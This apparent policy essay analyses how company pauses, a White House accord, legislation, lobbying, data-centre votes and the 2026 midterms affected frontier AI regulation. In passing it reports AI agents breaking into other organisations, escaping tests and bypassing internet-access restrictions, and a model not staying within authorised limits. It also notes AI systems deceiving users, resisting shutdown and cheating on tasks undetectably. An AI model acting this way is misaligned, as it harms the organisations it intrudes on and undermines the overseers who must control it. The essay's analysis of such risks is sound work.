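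In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Nobody at the company had forgotten the risk. The change makes sense if a pause by one company achieves little when a rival is close behind:

**delay to the most capable AI = the length of the pause or the company's lead, whichever is shorter**

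If a company two months ahead of its rivals pauses for six months, they catch up after two and lead for the next four. The pause delays the most capable AI by only two months, and a company that may be less careful builds it instead. This assumes that rivals ignore the pause, though some might welcome an excuse to slow down too. But the new policy offers the least protection in a close race, when companies are most tempted to take risks.

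OpenAI's policy constrained how it developed and released its new model, Astra, in the summer of 2026. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest risk level for hacking, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. It began releasing Astra on 3 September but gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities.

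### The pauses of 2026

Company leaders had known the argument about losing control of AI for a decade, but they did not halt work on their best models until their systems had broken into other organisations. On 18 August, about a month after the first such incident became public, OpenAI announced it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. At the end of the month, Anthropic said it had stopped outside hacking tests and suspended its riskier training for several weeks.

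The timing suggests that incidents were the cause, but awareness probably affected how the companies reacted. A company that thought of AI as ordinary software might have fixed the security hole and carried on. In September, after another agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI went further and stopped most training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools.

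OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is stronger evidence for informing insiders, because people outside the company had not seen the test results and so could not have demanded a delay over them. But the decision followed a summer of damaging publicity, and OpenAI might have decided differently on the same results a year earlier.

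A group of employees had also pressed for restraint in a July letter, "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that companies should limit how fast AI's capabilities advance so that safety research can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and said the question had been a main subject of discussion inside his company, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026). Musk also agreed, writing that "Dario is right."

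The similar titles suggest the employees influenced Amodei, though he may have reached the same view independently or responded to the summer's incidents. Employees have unusual power over AI companies because they are hard to replace and can easily join a competitor. They also know things that protesters outside the companies can't know.

Amodei proposed three measures: letting outside evaluators work inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic and OpenAI committed only to the first, which each can do without a rival's help. Coordination would solve the problem in the formula, because if every company pauses for six months, the most capable AI arrives six months later. Anthropic later went beyond outside evaluation when it decided to delay training its next model until January, but this was still a pause by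 one company.

Companies can also ask the state to impose the same rules on all of them. In September OpenAI called for mandatory safety rules, including independent assessments and conditions for slowing or stopping development. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* points out that rich companies can absorb the cost of such rules more easily than smaller competitors. The proposal could still reduce the risk, even if OpenAI made it partly for commercial reasons.

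### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump signed a one-page accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that those controls work, an independent outside auditor and oversight by their boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

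The summer's incidents seem to have influenced the accord's contents. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the promised controls include preventing models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. Public concern gave the signatories a further reason to act. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need to build public confidence. The companies had discussed these dangers for years before they all signed on the same day, so awareness alone can't explain the timing.

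At a meeting on 3 December, the companies that signed the accord agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). No court can enforce these deadlines, but a company that misses one will at least have to explain why.

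### Officials

Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first major American attempt to oversee frontier AI. It required companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to report their safety tests to the government. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden was alarmed by fake images of himself and by software that can copy a voice. Reed said a *Mission: Impossible* film in which an AI turns on humanity gave Biden more to worry about. Like Clinton with *The Cobra Event*, Biden was already interested, and the film probably only added to his concern.

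Like the White House post for health security, the order was as easy to abolish as to create. Trump repealed it on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued. His officials kept the federal institute that tests AI models, but took "safety" out of its name.

The Trump administration later returned to testing, and in June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before their release. Crowell & Moring say he seemed to be reacting to the models' hacking abilities. Officials who had dismissed warnings about extinction took a demonstrated threat to computer networks seriously. They still oppose compulsory approval, and The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* notes that one of Trump's executive orders rules out mandatory licences for new models.

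Controls on chip exports came from the same kind of insider work but had a different aim. Officials had accepted that AI would be powerful, and in October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to hold back its military. The controls may also have reduced the number of companies able to build the most dangerous systems.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, helped to loosen the controls on chip sales to China. In December 2025, after he had lobbied for months, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May officials had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, though none had yet shipped. Nvidia has since said it halted H200 shipments to China.

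The policy was changing again by late 2026. In November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, and leaders of both parties in the House supported adding stricter limits to the annual defence bill. A scandal involving Huang had given them a reason to revisit the subject. Campaigners who rely on access to a president have to expect industry to have it too, and Nvidia had far more to offer him than they did.

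Britain's AI Security Institute has lasted longer than Biden's order. Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023, a month before the extinction statement. The taskforce's chairman, the investor Ian Hogarth, had just published an article calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". The taskforce became a permanent institute that November, continued after the change of government in 2024, and was renamed in 2025. Transformer credits it with recruiting leading experts from AI companies and inspiring similar institutes in other countries.

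The institute employs people who can examine a model within days of receiving it, so a new government would lose useful expertise by closing it. Its research also informs other elites. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the institute has warned that more capable models could cheat on their tasks in ways that are harder to detect, and such findings have added to calls for a slower pace. But companies give the institute access voluntarily, and it can't stop them from releasing a model it considers dangerous.

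### Lawmakers

ControlAI's work in Britain is the best-documented attempt to inform lawmakers about extinction risk. By 5 May 2026 it had collected 125 signatures, using about three full-time advisers and over 160 meetings, lgonza reports. García Martínez, who did this work with colleagues at ControlAI, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first ten signatures were the hardest to get because nobody wanted to go first. The number then grew steadily until it reached 40 or 50, after which supporters began introducing the team to other lawmakers and meetings became easier to get.

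Staffers and MPs who saw the statement early had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". Policy experts gave similar warnings, according to Alfour. He sees the signatures as support for his view that lawmakers were uninformed rather than unpersuaded.

García Martínez's experience partly supports him. The lawmakers she met were very surprised to learn that no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive their users or resist being shut down. She also quotes an American campaigner who found at least five congressional offices unaware that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers.

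The signatures support Alfour less clearly. He counts 112 supporters from over 150 briefings, or about three in four, but some of them signed without a meeting or already supported the cause. The rate among previously uncommitted lawmakers, about half, is a fairer test. The other half heard the argument and remained unpersuaded or unwilling to say they were persuaded. Those who agreed to meet were probably also more receptive than the rest. lgonza puts the 125 signatories at about 8.9% of all British parliamentarians, which implies roughly 1,400 in total, so the 160 meetings reached at most about one in nine.

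lgonza's comparison with other British campaigns shows how fast ControlAI grew:

| Campaign | Lawmakers who signed | Time | Signatures per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | Debates and proposals, no law |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | No law |
| People's Pledge (vote on EU membership) | 87 | 1 year | 87 | Helped to bring about a referendum |
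| The Big Ask (climate) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | Climate Change Act |

The campaigns asked for different things, and supporting the Big Ask took less commitment than signing ControlAI's statement. Even so, the two campaigns that got what they wanted had many voters behind them. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask, and polls showed 61% support for a referendum before the People's Pledge began. ControlAI started with a subject that few voters or lawmakers knew, which makes its growth more impressive but leaves it less able to pressure lawmakers.

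One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez now suggests specific steps earlier in her conversations, and some supporters have taken them. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence. The government has since rejected the idea behind the amendment that would have let ministers shut down AI systems in an emergency, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

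On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a supporter of ControlAI, introduced a bill written by the group to ban superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that could cause serious damage to national security by making human authorities ineffective. This definition avoids a technical threshold that would soon be out of date, but regulators would have to judge what a system could do before anyone built it.

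Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government refused. Parliament scheduled the next debate for 13 November, but backbenchers' bills rarely become law without the government's help. ControlAI is also far short of majority support in the House of Commons. Only about 46 of its 125 signatories in May were MPs, which is 7% of all MPs.

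The security argument may have influenced ministers more than the demand for a ban did. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. The Jakarta Post argues that governments accept higher economic costs once they see AI as a security problem. They also bring in defence and intelligence agencies, whose officials may be more interested in having the technology than in stopping it.

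Miotti, the head of ControlAI, attributes much of lawmakers' interest to events. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti writes that an Anthropic engineer's resignation and public warning in September alerted lawmakers around the world, after a summer in which AI agents had escaped from their tests. ControlAI's briefings still mattered, because it already had dozens of supporters in Parliament and a bill ready when interest rose.

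The group has had some success elsewhere. More than 30 Canadian MPs and senators supported its call for an international ban, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. By March 2026 it had briefed more than 90 congressional offices in the United States, where lawmakers have since proposed much stricter laws. The bill Bernie Sanders proposed in September and Representative Greg Casar's House version would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. Both bills went to committees.

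Other members of Congress have proposed regulation that stops short of a ban. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI as of 4 December, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside companies and let officials limit how quickly capabilities grow. It has sponsors from both parties, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Its authors released it as a draft a month after an election in which AI mattered to many voters, so briefings alone can't explain their interest.

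### Military leaders

Military leaders have accepted some limits on AI, mostly to keep people in charge of weapons. A Pentagon directive from 2012, revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive does not ban them. The original directive came two years before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so fear of extinction from AI is unlikely to have prompted it.

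In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Commanders could see the danger without learning about superintelligence, because false alarms had nearly caused nuclear launches during the Cold War. The two countries also gave up little by agreeing, since neither had announced plans to let a computer launch its missiles. The agreement included no way to check whether either side kept it.

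In February 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, though it said its contract contained similar limits. Anthropic sued. The Pentagon could punish one supplier because others were ready to replace it.

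Some former defence leaders have supported much stricter limits on AI than those in office. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban. But Browne left the defence ministry in 2008 and Mullen retired in 2011, so neither would be held responsible if a rival built superintelligence first.

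## What public concern has done to AI policy

In polls since 2023, most Americans have said they want the government to regulate AI, but Congress has passed no law to control frontier models. Public concern has more clearly affected smaller decisions, though some politicians who cite it would have acted the same way regardless. Its effect is easiest to identify when a politician abandons a public position.

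In 2025, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas said that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". A year later, after voters turned against data centres, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for them, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some, and officials shut down the automatic system responsible. Voters' concern plausibly changed the state's policy, but it was mostly about water, noise and electricity bills.

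### The Senate vote of July 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Technology companies and investors wanted to avoid fifty different sets of rules. In the Senate the bill needed only a simple majority, and Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so four of them could remove the ban by voting with the Democrats.

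State officials were among the first to object to the ban. Forty attorneys general, about 260 state legislators and 17 Republican governors signed letters against it, partly to defend their own powers. Child safety groups wanted states to be free to regulate chatbots. Musicians wanted to keep a 2024 Tennessee law that protects singers from AI copies of their voices. Steve Bannon and other populist conservatives also campaigned against the ban, which they saw as a gift to big technology companies.

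Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect the musicians' law. On 29 June she agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor in the Senate, that would have shortened the ban to five years and made exceptions for children and artists. Campaigners said the exceptions were too weak, and she withdrew her support the next day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Even Cruz voted to remove it once he had lost, so the margin exaggerates the opposition. Two days earlier, a shorter ban had looked likely to pass.

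Blackburn's reversal makes this the best example of outside pressure changing a federal decision on AI, although some of that pressure came from governors and attorneys general, who are elites too. Concern about extinction had little to do with the outcome. AI safety groups lobbied against the ban, but the public arguments were about children, artists and states' rights. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican representative who said she had voted for the House bill without noticing the ban, came closest to the safety argument when she objected that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years.

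After the vote, Republican leaders tried again that November to get Congress to override state AI laws, and failed. In December President Trump acted without Congress, signing an order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Colorado had passed a broad AI law in 2024, but replaced it in May 2026 after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued. According to a privacy group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

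### State laws on frontier AI

In August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill meant to prevent catastrophes from frontier AI. Its author, the state senator Scott Wiener, had help from the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. It would have required companies to test their most expensive models for catastrophic dangers, keep the ability to shut them down and hire outside auditors. Polls by supporters found large majorities in favour. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed the bill, while Anthropic said, after amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

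Newsom then asked a group of academics for recommendations. Their June 2025 report emphasised transparency, and Wiener built his next bill around that. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who reveal dangers. It does not require outside audits. Anthropic endorsed it, other companies opposed it less strongly, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

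Opinion polls were favourable both times, so they can't explain why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the other. The expert report and the weaker opposition from companies are a better explanation. Public support may have made him reluctant to drop the subject after his veto, but it was not enough to get the stronger bill signed.

New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and supporters again had polls showing overwhelming approval. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million, then signed it that December. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had expressed support. New York kept one stricter rule, which requires companies to report a serious incident within 72 hours rather than California's usual 15 days.

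Illinois restored outside audits to the list of requirements in 2026. Public concern about AI was rising by then, but legislators could also build on two existing laws, and by September OpenAI was calling for independent assessments. The timing therefore doesn't show whether public concern or these other factors led to the change. AI laws do not always need companies' consent, though. In May, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that the technology industry's trade group had asked him to veto.

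The three frontier laws mainly help outsiders find out what companies are doing, and none of them limits how capable a model may become. This information is useful to insiders and campaigners, but it prevents a catastrophe only if somebody acts on it.

### Data centres

More citizens have organised against data centres than around any other issue connected with AI. Nazzaro and Frazin report that voters went against the centres on 40 of 41 local measures on 3 November, 21 of them in Ohio. Later counts, including Giella's in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026), put the figure at 46 of 47. Some of the measures are modest, such as a 180-day moratorium in Maine and a Kansas ban on one kind of battery storage (Talking Points Memo, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 2026).

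The same article reports an August survey of 1,000 Americans, in which 65% opposed a data centre in their community. Asked for their reasons, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry, and that distrust could reflect concerns other than extinction.

Blocking a data centre could still reduce the risk by leaving companies with less computing power to train their models. If computing power grows at a steady rate, the delay is roughly:

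**delay = time computing power takes to double × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − share of capacity lost))**

Suppose computing capacity doubles every year, local votes block 10% of it, and companies rebuild four-fifths of the blocked capacity elsewhere. The companies would lose 2% of their capacity, a delay of about 11 days. If several large states blocked 30% and companies could rebuild only half of that, they would lose 15%, a delay of about 12 weeks. These numbers are invented, and the true delay to frontier AI could be shorter because a company short of capacity can serve fewer customers and keep training its best models.

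Local votes do little to reduce extinction risk directly unless many large states act together, because companies can build data centres elsewhere. Those abroad are harder for American officials to inspect, and Musk responded to the votes by writing that data centres in space looked appealing.

They may do more by convincing politicians that opposing AI companies wins elections. But politicians can satisfy most opponents of data centres without regulating frontier AI. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect households from paying for data centres' electricity, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If the bill keeps electricity prices down, some voters will have less reason to oppose the next data centre.

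### The petition and Senator Sanders

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence concerned extinction much more directly. It demanded that the prohibition stay in place until there was scientific agreement on safety and strong public support for superintelligence. More than 100,000 people signed, but no government adopted the prohibition, and companies continued to pursue more capable models.

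The bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced eleven months later is stricter. Its ban would be permanent. Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." The sponsors explain in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* that the bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system that could destroy or disempower humanity. The proposed department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown, from existing systems.

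The petition may have made such a bill easier to propose, but nobody has shown that it persuaded Sanders. He was already calling for a halt to new data centres in December 2025, and he met Yudkowsky and Soares privately before he wrote the bill. Insiders also helped promote the bill. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer among the bill's supporters.

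The idea has since spread to other politicians. Abdul El-Sayed, who will join the Senate from Michigan in January, wants to ban both superintelligence and AI systems that design more capable successors. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to prohibit self-improving models until safeguards are in place. William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan after campaigning against local data centres and for a pause in AI development. His victory is encouraging for campaigners who want to start from local grievances, but one race isn't enough to tell which of his positions voters liked.

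### The campaign funds

Leading the Future, the industry's main campaign fund, began in August 2025 with a plan borrowed from the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent heavily to defeat its critics in 2024. The AI industry's critics soon had a fund of their own, Public First. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their records, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided:

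| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Backers include | Marc Andreessen, Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who were likely to win anyway. Its spending might still buy access to the winners, but this is also uncertain. For example, it spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed.

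The fund's best-known victory was over Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act. It spent $8 million against him in a Democratic congressional primary, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost in June. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total for the race and reports that the race accounted for more than two-fifths of the two networks' primary spending.

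Leading the Future lost support by winning that race. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested, and the fund's only named Democratic donor said he would not give again. By late October, just 5% of the AI funds' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Campaign finance experts told Sledge this was because the funds had realised how unpopular AI was. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports a different explanation from Leading the Future, that money has more effect in primaries, where few voters know the candidates.

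Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a Republican, lost a close general election despite industry spending to support her, in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Her Democratic opponent had campaigned on children's online safety, among other issues.

Public First is not a citizens' movement either, because much of its money comes from people who build frontier AI, and Anthropic would benefit from rules that it already meets and its rivals don't. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller fund with labour backing, is closer to a public campaign. It spent over $1 million opposing two congressional candidates, both of whom lost.

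### What part AI played in the midterms

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress. They will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters said data centres were crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor.

That 56% is not decisive, because voters could call as many issues important as they liked. In exit polls for a group of news organisations, nearly nine in ten called the cost of living a crucial or major factor, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) instead asked 3,000 voters to pick the five issues that mattered most. AI was not among the leading issues, which were, in order, inflation (60%), jobs, healthcare, pensions and Medicare, corruption, and immigration.

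Opposition to data centres may still have won Democrats some votes. In the August survey, people who opposed data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%, and the link remained after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. But people who were tired of Trump for other reasons may have turned against data centres because he was promoting them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republican voters opposed a data centre in their own area, but that Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

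In Texas, Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who called his halt on permits a pretence and promised a real one. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican who now runs an AI safety group, thinks Abbott might have done better by taking a firmer stand earlier, but doubts he would have won. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, calls the idea of an AI election "wish-casting" and says voters were judging Trump and the economy. The Democrats would probably have won Congress without the issue. It is more likely to have mattered in closer races and in states where companies are building the most.

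Extinction also became a topic in mainstream campaigns. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia accused technology executives of building bunkers while they warned that their creations could wipe out humanity.

### What followed the election

Politicians responded within weeks. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to help write bills and respond to serious incidents. Democrats promised hearings and subpoenas but have not agreed on who will lead the work. Some incoming committee heads have lobbied against a special AI panel because it would take over part of their jurisdiction.

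The election also seems to have strengthened one bill. The FRONTIER Act, which Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July, would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan, who could now expect a Democratic majority, proposed letting stricter state laws remain in force. The industry had been seeking the opposite since before the 99–1 vote. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

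The new majorities are still too small to make law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses. If every Democrat voted for an AI bill, its supporters would need:

**60 − 56 = 4 Republican senators to bring it to a vote**

**67 − 56 = 11 Republican senators and 290 − 259 = 31 Republican representatives to override a veto**

Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) predicts that Congress will investigate, delay and control budgets more than it legislates. Trump still has the executive powers he used against state laws, and days after the election he threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres overseas.

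### Why most voters have not got a federal law

Low salience best explains why senators did little to regulate AI from 2023 to 2025. Most Americans supported regulation, but few would have changed their vote over it, so senators had little electoral reason to act. This explanation is weaker now that politicians have seen data centres used against them in elections. It still applies to the risk of extinction, because senators can answer the most common complaints about AI with a bill on electricity prices, without addressing that risk.

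Lobbying is only part of the explanation, because the industry has also failed to get the law it wants. Companies have wanted Congress to override state AI rules since at least 2025, but voters, state officials and a few Republican senators have prevented it. Opponents can block a bill at many points in American lawmaking. This helps both the public and companies stop laws they dislike, but it favours companies when existing law leaves them free to develop AI.

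The president finds rivalry with China more persuasive than voters do. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), the Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes says the "beat China" message failed in places where her party needed it. The rivalry is a better reason to reject some policies than others. A halt by the United States alone might let China catch up. A requirement to report accidents would cause little delay, but Congress has not passed one either.

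Lack of time is a good explanation for the inaction since July, when the break-in at Hugging Face alarmed lawmakers and the FRONTIER Act was new. Page and Shapiro looked for policy changes a year after public opinion changed, and the Congress that voters chose in November has not yet met. But lack of time can't explain three years of inaction before July. The president's opposition is probably the largest obstacle for now, since he has resisted oversight that even Amodei, Altman and Musk have asked for.

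The new Congress will help to separate these explanations. Democrats can pass a frontier AI bill in the House without Republican votes, even if the president would veto it. If they don't try in 2027, low salience or lobbying will be the more likely reason. If the bill passes the House but fails in the Senate or is vetoed, public concern will have influenced most representatives but not enough to produce a law.

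### Is opinion on AI sorting by party?

Voters have begun to divide along party lines, but much less than they have over climate change. In the August survey, majorities of both parties opposed a local data centre, with 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans against. Polls on extinction show a similar gap, which has widened as liberals have become more worried. A Hart Research exit poll for the advocacy group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). The group campaigns against Republican energy policy, so that figure needs some caution.

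Politicians are dividing over AI along party lines faster than voters are. Democrats have campaigned against the industry, and the president has said that Americans who prefer "squalor" can do without data centres. If Zaller is right that voters take cues from political elites, they could learn which side their party is on from two years of Democratic bills and Republican vetoes. But Republicans are also sponsoring bills, and both parties are interested in restricting chips for China, which would make the party divide less clear to voters.

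Utah offers some evidence about whether Republican voters punish a politician who defies Trump on AI. In February 2026 the White House called a frontier safety bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it did not get past the state senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in June Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican senator in a primary and won by 69.5% to 30.5%. Many of those voters may not have heard of the bill, so the result shows only that opposing the White House on AI did not stop him from winning. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia will reintroduce the bill in the coming session.
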